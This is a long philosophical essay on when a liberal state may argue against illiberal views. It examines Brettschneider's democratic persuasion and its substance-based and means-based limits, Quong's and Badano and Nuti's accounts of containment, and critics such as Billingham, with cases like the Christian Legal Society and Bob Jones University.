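Greene sets three conditions for state persuasion: the state must not coerce, it must reveal itself as the speaker, and it must not be the only voice people can hear on the subject. The last condition explains his doubts about *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on counselling at publicly funded family planning clinics. Staff could tell a poor woman about carrying her pregnancy to term but not about abortion, even if she asked. Nobody forced her, but Greene worries that her choice would not be fully informed.

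Greene's theory deals quickly with the NPD voter, but it has a serious drawback. If persuasion needs no public justification, a town council under NPD control could also argue that minorities do not belong there. Greene offers some protection against this in a footnote, where he suggests that the US constitution's guarantee of equal protection might best be understood to stop government from denigrating people for their race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. But that limit is not neutral either, because it gives equal citizenship a special status that his theory was supposed to deny it.

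The state also taxed the NPD voter to pay for the leaflet, and because it collects taxes under threat of punishment, it arguably owes him a reason for how it spends them. This argument would subject almost everything a government does to public reason, including the labels in its museums. A defender of the leaflet can still accept the argument, because the leaflet consists of public reasons.

Brettschneider takes a middle position. He argues that the state speaks for all citizens, so in defending its basic values it should criticise only views that conflict with equal citizenship. He leaves room for other official speech, such as health warnings about smoking, which equal citizenship neither requires nor forbids. Officials may also give their own opinions on disputed questions when they speak for themselves. His view is more restrictive than Greene's, but it gives the targets of illiberal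 views protection that does not depend on who wins local elections.

Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher who defends and extends Rawls's theory, argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that perfectionist policies can be objectionable even without coercion, because they can still be paternalistic. On his account, an act is paternalistic if it aims to benefit someone and is motivated partly by a negative judgement about that person's ability to choose well, given the relevant information. If a government gives people opera tickets instead of the same sum in cash because it expects them to waste the cash, it fails to treat them as free and equal citizens who can run their own lives.

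That is a good objection to a campaign for opera or for a secular way of life, but it does not apply to the leaflet. The government is trying to protect the standing of the people whose rights the NPD voter would take away, not to improve the voter's life. A law against assault likewise protects the victim rather than the attacker. Officials would come closer to paternalism if they told racists they would be happier without their racism.

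### To whom does the state owe a justification?

Quong's direct answer to the NPD voter is that the state owes a justification only to reasonable citizens. In the 3:16am interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he explains that reasonable people disagree about justice within a shared ideal of fair cooperation, whereas their disagreements about the good life may have no common starting point. This helps explain why a liberal state may take sides on justice, even though people dispute it as fiercely as religion. A minister can defend equal voting rights by appealing to something all reasonable citizens accept, but could not defend atheism that way.

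It is less clear whether Quong has answered the NPD voter or just excluded him from the people who need an answer. If being reasonable means accepting liberal premises, then of course reasonable people can accept liberal conclusions. An essay in Liberal Currents objects that the reasonable always seem to be a narrow band of liberals, and that Rawls dismissed libertarian views out of hand. The essay prefers a test from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, based on whether people are culpable for holding their views. Others should not blame an Amish farmer who drives a buggy without lights on a busy road, because he has no access to the reasons that would make him blameworthy, but they can blame a Nazi, who knows or should know that his views are wrong.

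But many racists learned their views much as the Amish learn theirs, from parents and neighbours. Liberal Currents argues that others should tolerate a sincere Nazi unless he turns to manipulation or violence, and that people like him should have fewer liberties the closer they come to power. Sala and Giovanola (2021), in *The reasons of the unreasonable*, instead distinguish kinds of unreasonableness and argue that political liberals should be able to justify their theory to some of the people whom Rawls left out.

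Badano and Nuti (2024), in *Politicizing Political Liberalism*, give up trying to justify the exclusion to the people excluded. They argue that any regime will coerce some people without a justification those people accept. They also reject deeper justifications for the exclusion, such as the idea that it makes civic friendship possible. They appeal only to the ideal itself, in which people build a system of cooperation that is justifiable to everyone who cares whether others can accept it too. Someone who does not care about that cannot fairly complain when others stop looking for terms that suit him.

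Quong's position excludes dissenters by definition from the people to whom the state must justify itself, and Badano and Nuti argue that this is fair. It does seem fair to deny the NPD voter a veto. But someone without a veto can still have a claim to an explanation. Brettschneider's theory is more generous than Quong's on this point, because it would have the state send the NPD voter a leaflet explaining its reasons, while Quong's can complete the justification without him.

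### Containment

People who reject the terms of a liberal society can still vote, and there may be a great many of them. In a footnote, Rawls raised the idea of containing doctrines hostile to democratic freedoms. He expected that such doctrines would never disappear and compared containing them to dealing with war and disease, but he did not explain how to do it. *Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?* points out that the comparison is ambiguous, because people can try to prevent a disease from appearing or only from getting worse. Most Rawlsians have taken him to mean the latter.

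Quong offered an early account of containment in 2004. *Containment*, in his sense, deals with the ways in which illiberal views gain support, and it can involve restricting rights. He distinguishes it from the ordinary protection of rights, as when police stop the Klan from lynching someone. His two examples of containment concern hate speech and private schools that teach children to reject other people's equality. In both, he argues that the right exists because people are free and equal, so it cannot cover attempts to deny that status to others. In the 3:16am interview he says that neo-Nazis have no more right to march against other citizens' equality than they have to steal.

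Quong also thinks the state should hold back unless stability is really threatened, and he acknowledges that people in power have often suppressed their opponents' ideas. This restraint fits awkwardly with his view that neo-Nazis never had a right to march. If they have no such right, the state does not strictly need an emergency to stop them, and the threat test becomes a rule of caution that a confident government might drop. Brettschneider believes they do have the right, so he has a firmer reason to say the state should argue with them rather than stop them.

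*Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?* notes that Rawls, commenting on American prosecutions of political radicals, allowed restrictions on political speech only in a constitutional crisis that requires suspending democratic institutions. A far-right party's electoral success would not by itself justify such restrictions.

Badano and Nuti accept legal repression in an extreme case, but they object to a state that does nothing until then. They argue that a society committed to equal rights will try gentler measures long before it has to take anyone's rights away. In 2018 they proposed a *duty of pressure*, which requires reasonable citizens to press friends, relatives and colleagues to give up illiberal political views, using rhetoric as well as argument. In *Public Reason, Partisanship and the Containment of the Populist Radical Right* (2023), they added a duty for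 members of mainstream parties to develop new platforms that could win back voters from the radical right without borrowing its illiberal themes. A party can change the terms of debate, as Italy's Partito Radicale did in the 1970s and 1980s when it made party patronage a public issue by attacking it as *partitocrazia*, or rule by parties.

The 2024 book gives local governments duties too, including a duty to refuse cooperation when a central government violates basic rights. It arranges containment in three tiers:

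- The state may use mild measures, such as school curricula, at any time.
- Citizens, parties and local governments should act when support for liberal democracy begins to erode.
- The state may use legal repression only against a real threat to existing liberal institutions.

Democratic persuasion belongs to the first tier, and the second tier makes up for a weakness in it. Brettschneider's theory depends on a government that believes in equal citizenship. If a party hostile to that ideal took over the education ministry, it could rewrite the lessons, and someone outside the government would have to answer it. Badano and Nuti raise this objection to theories of democratic self-defence that focus on central government.

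Gentler methods are not necessarily better for stability. *Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?* proposes comparing bans and persuasion by counting both the people who visibly spread hateful views before and after the measure and everyone it affects, directly or indirectly. A ban might silence a few hundred extremists but lead a much larger public to think worse of its institutions. A clumsy persuasion campaign could do the same.

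### Arguing from someone else's beliefs

Rawls also described *reasoning from conjecture*, in which a speaker argues from her listener's own religious or philosophical beliefs to show that they support liberal principles or at least allow them. She must be open that she does not share those beliefs. A secular neighbour might tell the Hialeah councilman that, as she understands his faith, God values only worship that people choose freely, so he has a Christian reason to leave Santeria alone.

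If conjecture works, it gives the dissenter a reason he can accept on his own terms, so it is the best answer to someone who complains that the state argues from premises he rejects. But the state is badly placed to give that answer. An official who tells the councilman what the Bible really means is doing theology on the government's behalf, which is what the conservative believer feared. Greene reads Brettschneider as wanting to change some religious beliefs without entering theological debate, and that aim rules out most official use of conjecture.

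The method suits private citizens better than officials, especially citizens who share the listener's religion, but it will not reach everyone. Badano and Nuti think that most supporters of right-wing populism hold *partially comprehensive* doctrines, meaning they did not derive their politics from a religion or a philosophy. They may want a ban on new mosques for its own sake, and an argument about scripture would not change that. But many of them see themselves as defenders of liberal values, so others, including officials, can appeal to those values directly.

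### Is containment itself illiberal?

In *Gabriele Badano and Alasia Nuti* (2025), a review of their book, the political philosopher Kevin Vallier argues that containment undermines the liberalism it is supposed to defend. He concentrates on the duties of citizens, parties and local governments, so only some of his objections apply to official speech.

He predicts a loss of trust. People rarely agree when others call them unreasonable, and if friends and relatives keep pressing them, they may find liberals bossy, condescending and even authoritarian. Badano and Nuti reply that the duty of pressure also requires people to listen, but it is hard to listen well to someone whose mind one has a duty to change. The leaflet has an advantage here because it goes to every household and doesn't single anyone out.

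Vallier also argues that containment violates the moral integrity of conservative citizens and places burdens on them that others do not bear. Brettschneider has the best reply, which is that a right to hold a belief does not include a right to hold it unchallenged. The softer measures do not take away anyone's legal rights. The government does criticise the NPD voter and not his Muslim neighbour, but only the voter supports taking away the other's rights.

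The Covid-19 pandemic is Vallier's main example. He writes that officials silenced discussion of the virus's origins and of whether lockdowns worked, and that local governments restricted religious gatherings. In his view, this strengthened populist movements and caused a credibility crisis in public health institutions that may last for generations. The example is a weak case against democratic persuasion. Brettschneider's limits on means and on substance would rule out both measures, because closing a church or suppressing an opinion is coercion, and asking where a virus came from does not deny anybody's equality. Vallier could still answer that officials who believe they are containing something dangerous are unlikely to respect those limits.

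He also objects that Badano and Nuti treat populism as a symptom to manage and neglect its causes, such as institutional failures over migration, economic security and responsive government. This is partly unfair, since Badano and Nuti want societies to address legitimate grievances, including through the new platforms they demand from parties. But they don't accept a grievance as an excuse for supporting a programme of exclusion. A government can reopen a town's hospital while also arguing against residents who blame Muslims for its closure.

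Vallier compares the duty of pressure to the duty to vote, because one person's effort makes so little difference in either case. He adds that if only some people take up the duty of pressure, they may do more harm than good. A defender could reply that a voter may reconsider after several people he trusts have challenged him on different occasions. The problem hardly arises for official speech, since a chancellor can address the whole country without waiting for anyone to join in.

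Vallier fears that liberals will classify reasonable objections as unreasonable and then dismiss them, and this matters more when the state does the persuading. To guard against such mistakes, Badano and Nuti count a view as unreasonable only if it denies freedom, equality, fairness or the acceptance of pluralism. Someone who wants less immigration need not deny any of these, while someone who wants to deport Muslim citizens does. But officials can stretch a definition, and their errors reach more people than a private citizen's. If a ministry wrongly calls someone a racist in a leaflet, the whole country may read the accusation before the ministry can apologise.

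## Which beliefs may the state argue against, and who decides?

Brettschneider's *substance-based limit* restricts which beliefs the state may try to change, to keep officials from treating every opinion they dislike as an attack on equality. Under it, the state may condemn a view only if the view is openly hostile to free and equal citizenship or "implausibly compatible with it". The second condition covers people who claim to support equality but should not be believed, such as white racists who say they only want equal treatment for whites. Without it, the Klan could escape official criticism by rewriting its leaflets in the language of civil rights.

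*Averting Two Dystopias* gives the example of segregationists, who said that "separate but equal" schools were compatible with equal protection of the law until the Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) why they were not. Brettschneider also lists three ways of opposing equal citizenship: denying that all citizens have equal rights, refusing to recognise minorities or women as equal citizens, and defending discrimination in education or employment. The third applies to many people outside the Klan, since many who would never take away anyone's vote defend some kind of unequal treatment at school or work.

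### From the Klan to the Christian Legal Society

The Klan is the easy case. It opposes equal citizenship openly, so officials can condemn it without weighing any arguments about compatibility.

On Brettschneider's view, the state may not criticize people for opposing affirmative action, because someone who wants universities to ignore race in admissions can plausibly claim to be defending equal treatment. This holds even if she is wrong.

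Brettschneider's general exemption for inegalitarian theology covers a preacher who teaches that unbelievers will burn in hell. Nobody has to reconcile that belief with equality, because it concerns God's judgement, not the law. The preacher would lose the exemption if he added that unbelievers should not hold public office.

The Catholic Church's male-only priesthood is closer to politics, because it keeps women out of positions of authority in a large and influential institution. Brettschneider exempts it too. Billingham reports that he considers the case at least ambiguous, because refusing to ordain women does not necessarily deny them equal status in society at large. Lever (2015), in *Democratic Equality and Freedom of Religion*, quotes a passage in which Brettschneider extends the exemption to Orthodox Jews because, he says, neither community dissuades women from taking part in democratic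 society as equal citizens. Brettschneider (2014) discussed the priesthood again in *Democratic Persuasion and Freedom of Speech*, a reply to critics that Billingham cites as further support for this reading.

Brettschneider thinks the state should not campaign against the headscarf or the burqa, because it is unclear whether they conflict with equal citizenship. Some observers see wearing them as a sign of women's subordination, while others see it as an act of faith.

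Brettschneider is much less cautious about the Christian Legal Society (CLS), an association of Christian lawyers and law students. Its members had to renounce "unbiblical" behaviour, including sex outside a marriage between a man and a woman, and it turned away anyone who defended such behaviour or engaged in it without repenting. Hastings College of the Law, a public college, required student groups to accept all comers, so it refused to recognise the CLS chapter, which lost access to funding and other benefits. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2010), treating the policy as neutral between viewpoints. Brettschneider agrees with the result but not with the reason. He thinks the membership rule denied the equal status of gay citizens, and that the college had no need to be neutral about that. When defenders say the rule concerned behaviour and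 not identity, he replies that being gay is not a choice.

### Any plausible argument, or the better one?

Billingham doubts that a single test can produce all these verdicts. In most cases Brettschneider exempts a belief if there is *some plausible argument* that it is compatible with equal citizenship. For the Christian Legal Society, he seems to require that *the better argument* support compatibility.

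Defenders of the society can make several plausible arguments. A person can support every legal right of gay citizens and still disapprove of gay sex, and sexual behaviour is a choice even if orientation is not. Some Christians deny on theological grounds that sexual identities exist. The rule also excluded unmarried heterosexuals who had sex, and an association does not normally demean people by excluding them for rejecting its purpose. Billingham does not claim that these arguments succeed, but they are not obviously absurd, which was enough in the case of opponents of affirmative action.

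*Brettschneider and 'democratic persuasion'* (Alexander, 2017) is more scathing. Alexander, a legal scholar, argues that if condemning conduct amounts to condemning a class of people, then a society that expels adulterers denies their equal citizenship. The comparison is a little unfair, because people choose to commit adultery and Brettschneider's point is that they do not choose their sexual orientation. Alexander also wrongly says that the rule kept people only out of leadership, when it applied to ordinary members as well. Still, he is right that Brettschneider dismisses the distinction between status and conduct too quickly.

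That distinction also makes Brettschneider's verdict on the priesthood look odd. The Catholic Church excludes women from ordination because they are women, and nothing they do can change that. CLS would have admitted a celibate gay student who accepted its teaching. Brettschneider therefore criticises a rule about conduct and leaves alone a rule about status, which is the reverse of what his argument against CLS suggests.

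He might justify the difference by what membership leads to. He discussed the Princeton alumni club to which Justice Samuel Alito had belonged, which excluded women and Black people, and wrote that such a choice matters more when a club is linked to jobs and to political and financial power. A society for future lawyers could be such a club, but officials would then need evidence that CLS membership helped people's careers. They would also have to ask the same question about the Church, whose bishops have considerable political influence.

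Brettschneider needs the more permissive test. If the state could criticise any view with the weaker argument, his exemption for opponents of affirmative action would last only as long as officials thought the dispute was close. But applying the permissive test consistently would probably require him to exempt CLS too.

A shifting test also causes practical problems. Billingham points out that Brettschneider's verdicts often depend on details, such as the Catholic Church's history and its attitude to women in public office. Such judgements are hard to turn into a general rule, so officials get a lot of discretion and groups cannot tell in advance what officials will censure. Lever is less worried about discretion. She thinks it is often hard to know how best to protect freedom and equality, and that giving officials more room to choose, while holding them more closely to account, might work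 better than a strict limit. That is reasonable for many policies, but less reassuring for a small religious group that few voters would defend.

### Thin and thick equality

Much of the disagreement about particular cases comes from different views of how much equal citizenship includes. On a *thin* reading, it requires only that the law protect everyone's basic rights because all citizens have the same public status. Billingham lists bodily integrity, freedom of expression and association, a fair trial, and the right to vote and stand for office. A *thick* reading adds other rights and may also set standards for how people treat one another inside private associations.

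Billingham thinks Brettschneider's general statements are fairly thin but that his verdicts often rely on a thicker reading. For instance, Brettschneider strongly hints that opposing gay marriage is incompatible with respect for equal citizenship. Billingham adds that an even thicker reading could include limits on economic inequality, acceptance of public reason, and democracy inside private groups, and he cannot see what basis Brettschneider would have for excluding these. The table shows which views the state could criticize under each reading.

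| View | Thin reading | Thicker reading, as in the CLS verdict | Thickest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some citizens should lose the vote | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state should not recognise gay marriage | No | Yes | Yes |
| A religious society may exclude people who have sex outside heterosexual marriage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wives should raise the children while husbands earn the income | No | Probably | Yes |
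| Very large differences in wealth are fair | No | No | Yes |
| Laws may rest on religious reasons alone | No | No | Yes |
| Churches and clubs need not elect their leaders | No | No | Yes |

The state argues with a fringe on the thin reading, but with most churches, many economists and a large part of the electorate on the thickest. Brettschneider would object to the thickest reading, since he expressly exempts theories about the distribution of wealth. But liberals who follow Rawls often think that respect for free and equal citizens rules out very large economic inequalities, so he needs to explain to them why he exempts those theories.

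Under the thick reading, the range of views the state may argue against also tends to grow. Gay marriage was once highly controversial even among people who thought of themselves as liberals, and many now regard it as a basic requirement of equality. Billingham does not think they are mistaken, but he worries that each time liberals come to a fuller understanding of equality, the state acquires new opponents, including people whose opinions have not changed.

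Alexander expects this because he finds thin readings unsatisfying. He calls them philosophical "cop-outs" because he thinks "free and equal" ought to have definite consequences for the choice between, say, libertarianism and a welfare state. He doesn't argue for this, and it seems too strong. A thin reading does have definite consequences, since it condemns the NPD's whole programme. Libertarians and socialists can agree that nobody should lose the vote because of their religion, though they agree about little else.

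His examples of borderline speech are harder to answer. Someone might say that the CIA should not employ Muslims because their beliefs are a security risk, while insisting that he regards Muslims as having equal worth. Someone else might defend discrimination against Black people or women on statistical grounds rather than out of contempt. Both are defending discrimination in employment or elsewhere, so both seem to fall under Brettschneider's list. But each will say that his view is about risk, not anyone's standing as a citizen, and an official has to decide whether to believe him.

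Alexander also thinks Brettschneider targets the wrong views. The Klan is tiny, and Alexander believes that economic decline, or laws that force large religious groups to act against their consciences, would endanger equal citizenship far more. He doubts that anyone wants the government to campaign against its critics' economic policies on that basis. But the substance-based limit allows the state to argue against a view because it denies citizens' equality, not because of what might happen if people acted on it. A reckless budget may help bring an authoritarian party to power without denying anyone's equality, so the limit rightly leaves it to ordinary politics.

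### Must officials become theologians?

Many of the disputed beliefs are religious, and outsiders can easily misread them. An official deciding whether the male-only priesthood demeans women would have to know what Catholics think a priest is. To decide about CLS, she would need a view on whether God made people with sexual identities at all. Billingham thinks a liberal state should avoid such inquiries as far as it can.

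Billingham objects partly because he thinks officials are not competent to judge religious doctrine. Courts already resist settling disputes about what a religion teaches for the same reason. He also thinks believers have a legitimate interest in working out their own doctrines without their public standing depending on the government's approval. Even groups that receive approval may resent having been examined.

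He accepts that a state must sometimes make judgements that contradict a group's account of itself. If a sect holds a member against her will, a court can find that it has violated her rights, whatever its scriptures say. But the court is judging what the sect did to her, whereas an official engaged in democratic persuasion may have to judge what a doctrine means and whether it is acceptable.

Brettschneider could avoid some of this by relying on the reason he gives for exempting Catholics and Orthodox Jews. Whether a religious community discourages women from voting or standing for office is a question of fact that an official can investigate without reading theology. But this test would not produce all the verdicts he wants. It would probably clear CLS because, as Billingham notes, the society's ideal of a Christian lawyer was never a standard for good citizenship. It might also count against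 the Catholic Church. Lever points to the Church's opposition to abortions that protect women's health, and to members of its hierarchy who threatened to excommunicate Catholic politicians for not following its line on abortion in office.

Lever also asks whether a state that wants more democratic religions could support reformers inside them, for example by funding a breakaway Catholic adoption agency that contests the Church's teaching on gay parents. She sees possible advantages in giving more choices to citizens who already want change, without lecturing anybody. However, the state would still have to decide which side of a religious dispute deserved its help. Funding one side could involve officials in theology at least as deeply as criticising the Church would.

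### Whose message is it?

Alexander points out that particular people always decide what the state says. State and local school boards choose the history textbooks, and teachers decide what to do with them. An official at the tax authority decides whether a university keeps its tax exemption. Each has their own idea of what liberalism requires, and elections change who decides.

Brettschneider agrees that the state has many voices. In *Averting Two Dystopias* he says that no single part of it has a monopoly on interpreting democratic values, and that presidents, judges, legislators, local officials and citizens protesting against injustice can all appeal to them. A mayor may therefore publicly contradict a minister, but that does not settle which of them is right, and a minister usually has more money and a bigger audience.

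Alexander gives the example of luck egalitarians, who think it unfair for people to be worse off through bad luck they did not choose. If they controlled the government and thought their theory followed from equal citizenship, they could denounce libertarians and stricter egalitarians as illiberal. After they lost power, their rivals would denounce them in turn. Brettschneider can reply that his limit exempts theories of distribution, so both governments would clearly be breaking it.

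Affirmative action is a more difficult example. Suppose a new government believes that equal citizenship requires universities to prefer applicants from racial groups they used to exclude. Its education ministry produces lessons and advertisements arguing that race-blind admissions preserve the effects of past exclusion. The advertisements name a group that campaigns for race-blind admissions and say that it denies minorities equal citizenship. The ministry does not ban the group or fine its members.

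Five years later the group's allies win an election. The same ministry, using the same budget, replaces the lessons with new ones explaining that equal citizenship forbids judging applicants by race. In its advertisements, it names the organisations that supported the earlier policy and accuses them of defending racial discrimination, though they are also free to carry on.

Both ministries use only speech and appeal to equal citizenship. Each can even cite Brettschneider's list of illiberal views, because each accuses its opponents of defending discrimination in education. Brettschneider would say both have broken the limit, since each side in the dispute has a plausible idea of what equality requires. He would surely be correct, but each ministry will deny that the other side's idea is plausible, and the officials who apply the limit are the ones it is supposed to restrain.

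The exchange also harms people who have no interest in university admissions. A pupil who sits through both sets of lessons may conclude that "equal citizenship" means whatever the party in power believes. If the ministry later publishes a leaflet against a party like the NPD, he has good reason to think the leaflet also just reflects the governing party's beliefs.

Brettschneider thinks official speech can be unacceptable even when it coerces nobody. He thinks the abortion-counselling rule in *Rust v. Sullivan* broke the substance-based limit, because it kept citizens from learning about their own legal rights and so treated them as unable to decide for themselves. His theory therefore gives citizens grounds to condemn either ministry but no way to stop the advertisements, for which they may have to rely on courts, journalists or the next election.

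Alexander thinks Brettschneider's choice of examples shows how partisan such judgements become. He complains that the book attacks the Klan and Bob Jones University but exempts Catholics and Orthodox Jews, and never mentions the antisemitism of the New Black Panthers. That omission doesn't amount to an exemption, since Brettschneider's principles plainly cover antisemitism of any origin. The complaint about Catholics and Orthodox Jews is stronger, given how differently Brettschneider treats CLS. If a philosopher with time to reflect applies the limit unevenly, a government press office in an election year will probably apply it even less evenly.

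### When officials do not mean it

Officials may also praise equality while treating people unequally. West calls this the *Hypocritical State* and presents it as a third dystopia alongside Brettschneider's Hateful Society and Invasive State. The speeches make the unequal treatment look legitimate, and the people subjected to it begin to doubt what they can see for themselves.

West's main example is American criminal justice, which punishes crack cocaine far more harshly than powder cocaine and executes a disproportionate number of Black people, whatever officials say about defendants' dignity. She gives the ratio between the two drugs as 100 to 1, although Congress had reduced it to 18 to 1 in 2010, four years before she wrote. Even at the lower ratio, defendants facing longer sentences for crack might find it hard to listen to officials talk about equal dignity.

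The substance-based limit does not guard against a hypocritical government, whose speeches would all comply with it by defending equal citizenship and attacking only its opponents. To detect the hypocrisy, citizens have to compare the speeches with sentencing records, school budgets and police conduct. West thinks Brettschneider overlooked the danger because he imagined a state that sincerely believes in equality and acts on it.

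Hypocritical speech can still help the people it is meant to deceive. Brettschneider treats Martin Luther King Jr. as a model of democratic persuasion by a citizen, and King built much of his case on promises of equality that American governments had made and broken. A government that has publicly committed itself to equal citizenship is easier to embarrass than one that has not. But this works only if its critics are free to speak and someone with power is willing to listen.

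### A narrower limit

Billingham would still allow democratic persuasion, but only against groups that clearly and actively oppose the thin version of equal citizenship, such as the Klan and the NPD. The state would leave alone people who accept everyone's basic rights but reject other liberal ideas, including CLS, the Catholic Church and opponents of gay marriage. Private citizens could argue with them as much as they like.

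The thin version has the advantage that officials would have fewer cases to decide and would seldom need to study anyone's theology. Its limit would also move more slowly as opinions changed. Billingham allows that even this version may come to include more over time, but he would reserve it for flagrant denials of basic rights.

He may have made it too narrow. Suppose an association of landlords urges its members not to rent to Black tenants. It does not propose to take away anyone's vote, free speech or right to a fair trial, so its view does not clearly conflict with anything on Billingham's list of basic rights. He could reply that the landlords give Black citizens an inferior moral or political status, which he says even the thin version rules out. But critics of CLS say the same about its membership rule, so this reply would reopen the dispute over the thin and thick versions.

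A better version would add equal access to housing, work and education to the list. People need these to live as citizens at all, whereas a student can do without membership of a religious society whose teaching she rejects. The landlords would then be a proper target, but CLS would not. Some cases would still be hard, such as a professional club that controls access to good jobs, but officials could settle many of them by finding out what people lose by being excluded rather than by interpreting anyone's beliefs.

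The state can narrow its list of targets and still explain its laws. Billingham accepts that people should keep defending policies that extend citizens' rights. A minister could tell the public that the law recognises gay marriage for the sake of equality, without describing the churches that disagree as enemies of equal citizenship. Those churches will notice that her reasons count against their view, but that is different from being named in a government advertisement.

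The narrower limit would also make abuse by the two education ministries easier to detect. People who want race-blind admissions and people who want racial preferences both accept that everyone may vote, speak, stand for office and go to university. To denounce either group, a ministry would have to claim that the group was trying to take away one of those rights, and most voters could see that this was false.

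## When does state persuasion become coercion?

A government that has correctly identified a group that denies equal citizenship must still decide how hard to press it. It could criticise the group in a speech, cancel its grant, tax its income or dismiss its members from public jobs. Brettschneider's *means-based limit* bars the state from trying to change citizens' views by any method that violates fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, conscience or association. He thinks the state can respect this limit by using its expressive power rather than its coercive power, so the measures it may use depend largely on what he counts as coercion.

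Brettschneider, adapting Nozick's definition, treats coercion as a threat of punishment meant to prohibit an action, an expression or a belief. The threat does not have to work, since laws against burglary are coercive even though some people still commit it. It can also be justified, as it is in laws against murder, so he rejects "moralised" definitions, which count an act as coercion only if it lacks a justification. His test is whether the state is trying to deny people a choice. A ban on Klan meetings does that, while a speech against the Klan leaves its members free to ignore it. Fox (2016) points out in *The Limits of Democratic Persuasion* that Brettschneider also excludes subliminal methods but allows emotional appeals.

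### From a speech to a dismissal

The table lists five things a state might do about people who oppose equal citizenship, in rough order of pressure.

| What the state does | What the target loses |
|---|---|
| An official criticises the group | Some of its reputation |
| The state builds a monument or creates a holiday to honour people the group despises | Nothing material |
| The state refuses the group a grant | Money it hoped to get |
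| The state withdraws the group's tax exemption | Money it already had, every year |
| A public employer dismisses a member | A salary, and perhaps a career |

The order is only rough, because a charity that depends on government grants may suffer more from losing one than a rich university would from losing its exemption. In his 2010 article, Brettschneider treats all five measures as non-coercive. He would let students who oppose admitting women and racial minorities speak on campus and write in the student newspaper, but he denies that a public university has to fund their club.

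Some people would call even the state's speech coercive, because the state is so much more powerful than any citizen. Billingham thinks this goes too far, though he leaves open whether official condemnation could amount to a "symbolic sanction".

Schools are hard to place on the list because children have to attend them. Brettschneider answers that teachers should reason with pupils, without silencing those who disagree or making them recite a pledge. Lever doubts that "coercion" and "persuasion" are enough to describe such cases. A government may make school compulsory because it wants educated citizens, or because it wants to help a girl who already wants to study but whose family disapproves. In the second case, a coercive law gives her a choice. Lever adds that new opportunities can change what people want and believe, even if nobody threatens them or argues with them.

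### Bob Jones and Westboro

In the United States, a charity, school or church with tax-exempt status pays no federal income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The Internal Revenue Service revoked this status for Bob Jones University, an evangelical college that banned interracial dating, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). The government did not close the college or punish its leaders.

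In a 2012 interview, Public Ethics Radio's *Corey Brettschneider on Hate Speech*, Brettschneider defended the ruling by arguing that a subsidy is not the same as a right. As evidence, he noted that the university survived and long refused to give in. It kept the dating ban until 2000.

He proposed the same treatment for Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets military funerals because it believes God is punishing America for supporting gay rights. He argued that the state should protect the protests, especially when the church holds them out of the families' sight, but should revoke the church's nonprofit status, because the public indirectly subsidises the church whenever a donor deducts a gift to it.

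Denying Westboro Baptist Church a tax exemption because of its opinions would go further than the Supreme Court's ruling against Bob Jones University, which lost its exemption over rules that it imposed on its own students. The Court reasoned that tax exemption is for organisations that benefit the public, and that racial discrimination in education clearly conflicts with public policy. *Symmetry and Speech* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, notes that the Court wanted officials to deny exemption only where there is "no doubt" of such a conflict. The IRS has rarely applied the ruling to anything except racial discrimination in education. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but wrote separately that exemptions also help to limit "the influence of governmental orthodoxy".

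### Could a driver pay to park?

Brettschneider expects critics to say that losing money is a sanction too, and he answers by contrasting a lost subsidy with a parking fine. He argues that a city that fines drivers for stopping in a red zone is trying to force them to stay out, and isn't offering them the option of paying to park there. A state that offers money is trying to convince people to make one choice while leaving them free to make the other.

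Billingham objects that Brettschneider's test would count no threat as coercive, because the person who receives it can always decide to accept the consequences. If the state does not coerce a university that can keep its rule by giving up its exemption, then a city does not coerce a driver who can park in the red zone and pay the fine. But a fine is a standard example of coercion.

Billingham prefers Nozick's original wording, in which the coercer aims to keep someone from *choosing* to do something. The city wants drivers to choose not to park in the red zone, and a state that threatens to withdraw a group's tax exemption wants the group to choose to drop its rule or its opinion. Both threats are coercive on this wording. Nozick also thought that a threat coerces only if it succeeds, so on his view the IRS did not coerce Bob Jones University while it held out. But Brettschneider explicitly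 drops that condition, so he cannot use the university's defiance to show that the IRS did not coerce it.

On Brettschneider's account, the state coerces a college if it fines it for banning interracial dating, but not if it withdraws the college's tax exemption for the same reason, even when the college loses the same amount. Suppose two colleges have such a ban, and each receives $1 million a year from investments and $1 million in gifts. The state withdraws the first college's exemption, so the college now pays 20% tax on its investment income, or $200,000. Its donors also lose a tax saving of 30 cents on every dollar they gave, which had reduced the cost of their gifts to $700,000. If they continue to spend $700,000, the college receives $300,000 less in gifts, which brings its total loss to $500,000 a year. The state leaves the second college's exemption in place but fines it $500,000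 a year. Either college can keep its ban and operate on $1.5 million a year instead of $2 million.

A fine and a parking fee can take the same amount of money, but only the fine marks conduct as forbidden. A city may eventually tow the car of a driver who keeps parking in a red zone and paying the fines, but it is happy for anyone who pays the meter to park. If officials withdraw a tax exemption from a college that discriminates by race only because they want to stop spending public money on discrimination, they should be happy for the college to keep discriminating and paying tax forever, and the tax is like the meter. But Brettschneider also wants the loss of money to give groups a reason to change. The more a state uses an exemption for that purpose, the more withdrawing it resembles a fine.

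Billingham reports that Brettschneider thinks it would be coercive to tax individuals at different rates because of their opinions, so Brettschneider needs to explain why groups are different. He suggests in places that the difference depends on what people generally perceive as coercive. Billingham cites Song's reply in *The Liberal Tightrope* (2014) that a group threatened with the loss of its exemption will probably see that as coercive too. Her objection is a good reason not to rely on perceptions, since the people who make a threat and the people who receive it will often disagree about whether it is coercive.

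Brettschneider might say instead that individuals, but not groups, have a right to equal tax treatment. Billingham answers that this either allows coercion as long as it violates no rights, or defines coercion as a violation of rights. Brettschneider rejected the second, moralised definition, and it would make the means-based limit redundant, because the limit would forbid only what people's rights already forbid.

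The distinction between groups and individuals is also hard to maintain because exemptions affect donors' own tax bills. In the invented example, a woman who gives $1,000 to the first college pays $300 more tax than a neighbour who gives the same amount to an ordinary college, so the state is taxing her more because of the cause she supports.

### When is a withheld benefit a penalty?

To tell whether the state has penalised a group or just declined to help it, we need a *baseline*, meaning the position the group would otherwise be in. A group that loses its tax exemption is worse off if the baseline is its own position last year, but not if the baseline is the position of a business that never had an exemption.

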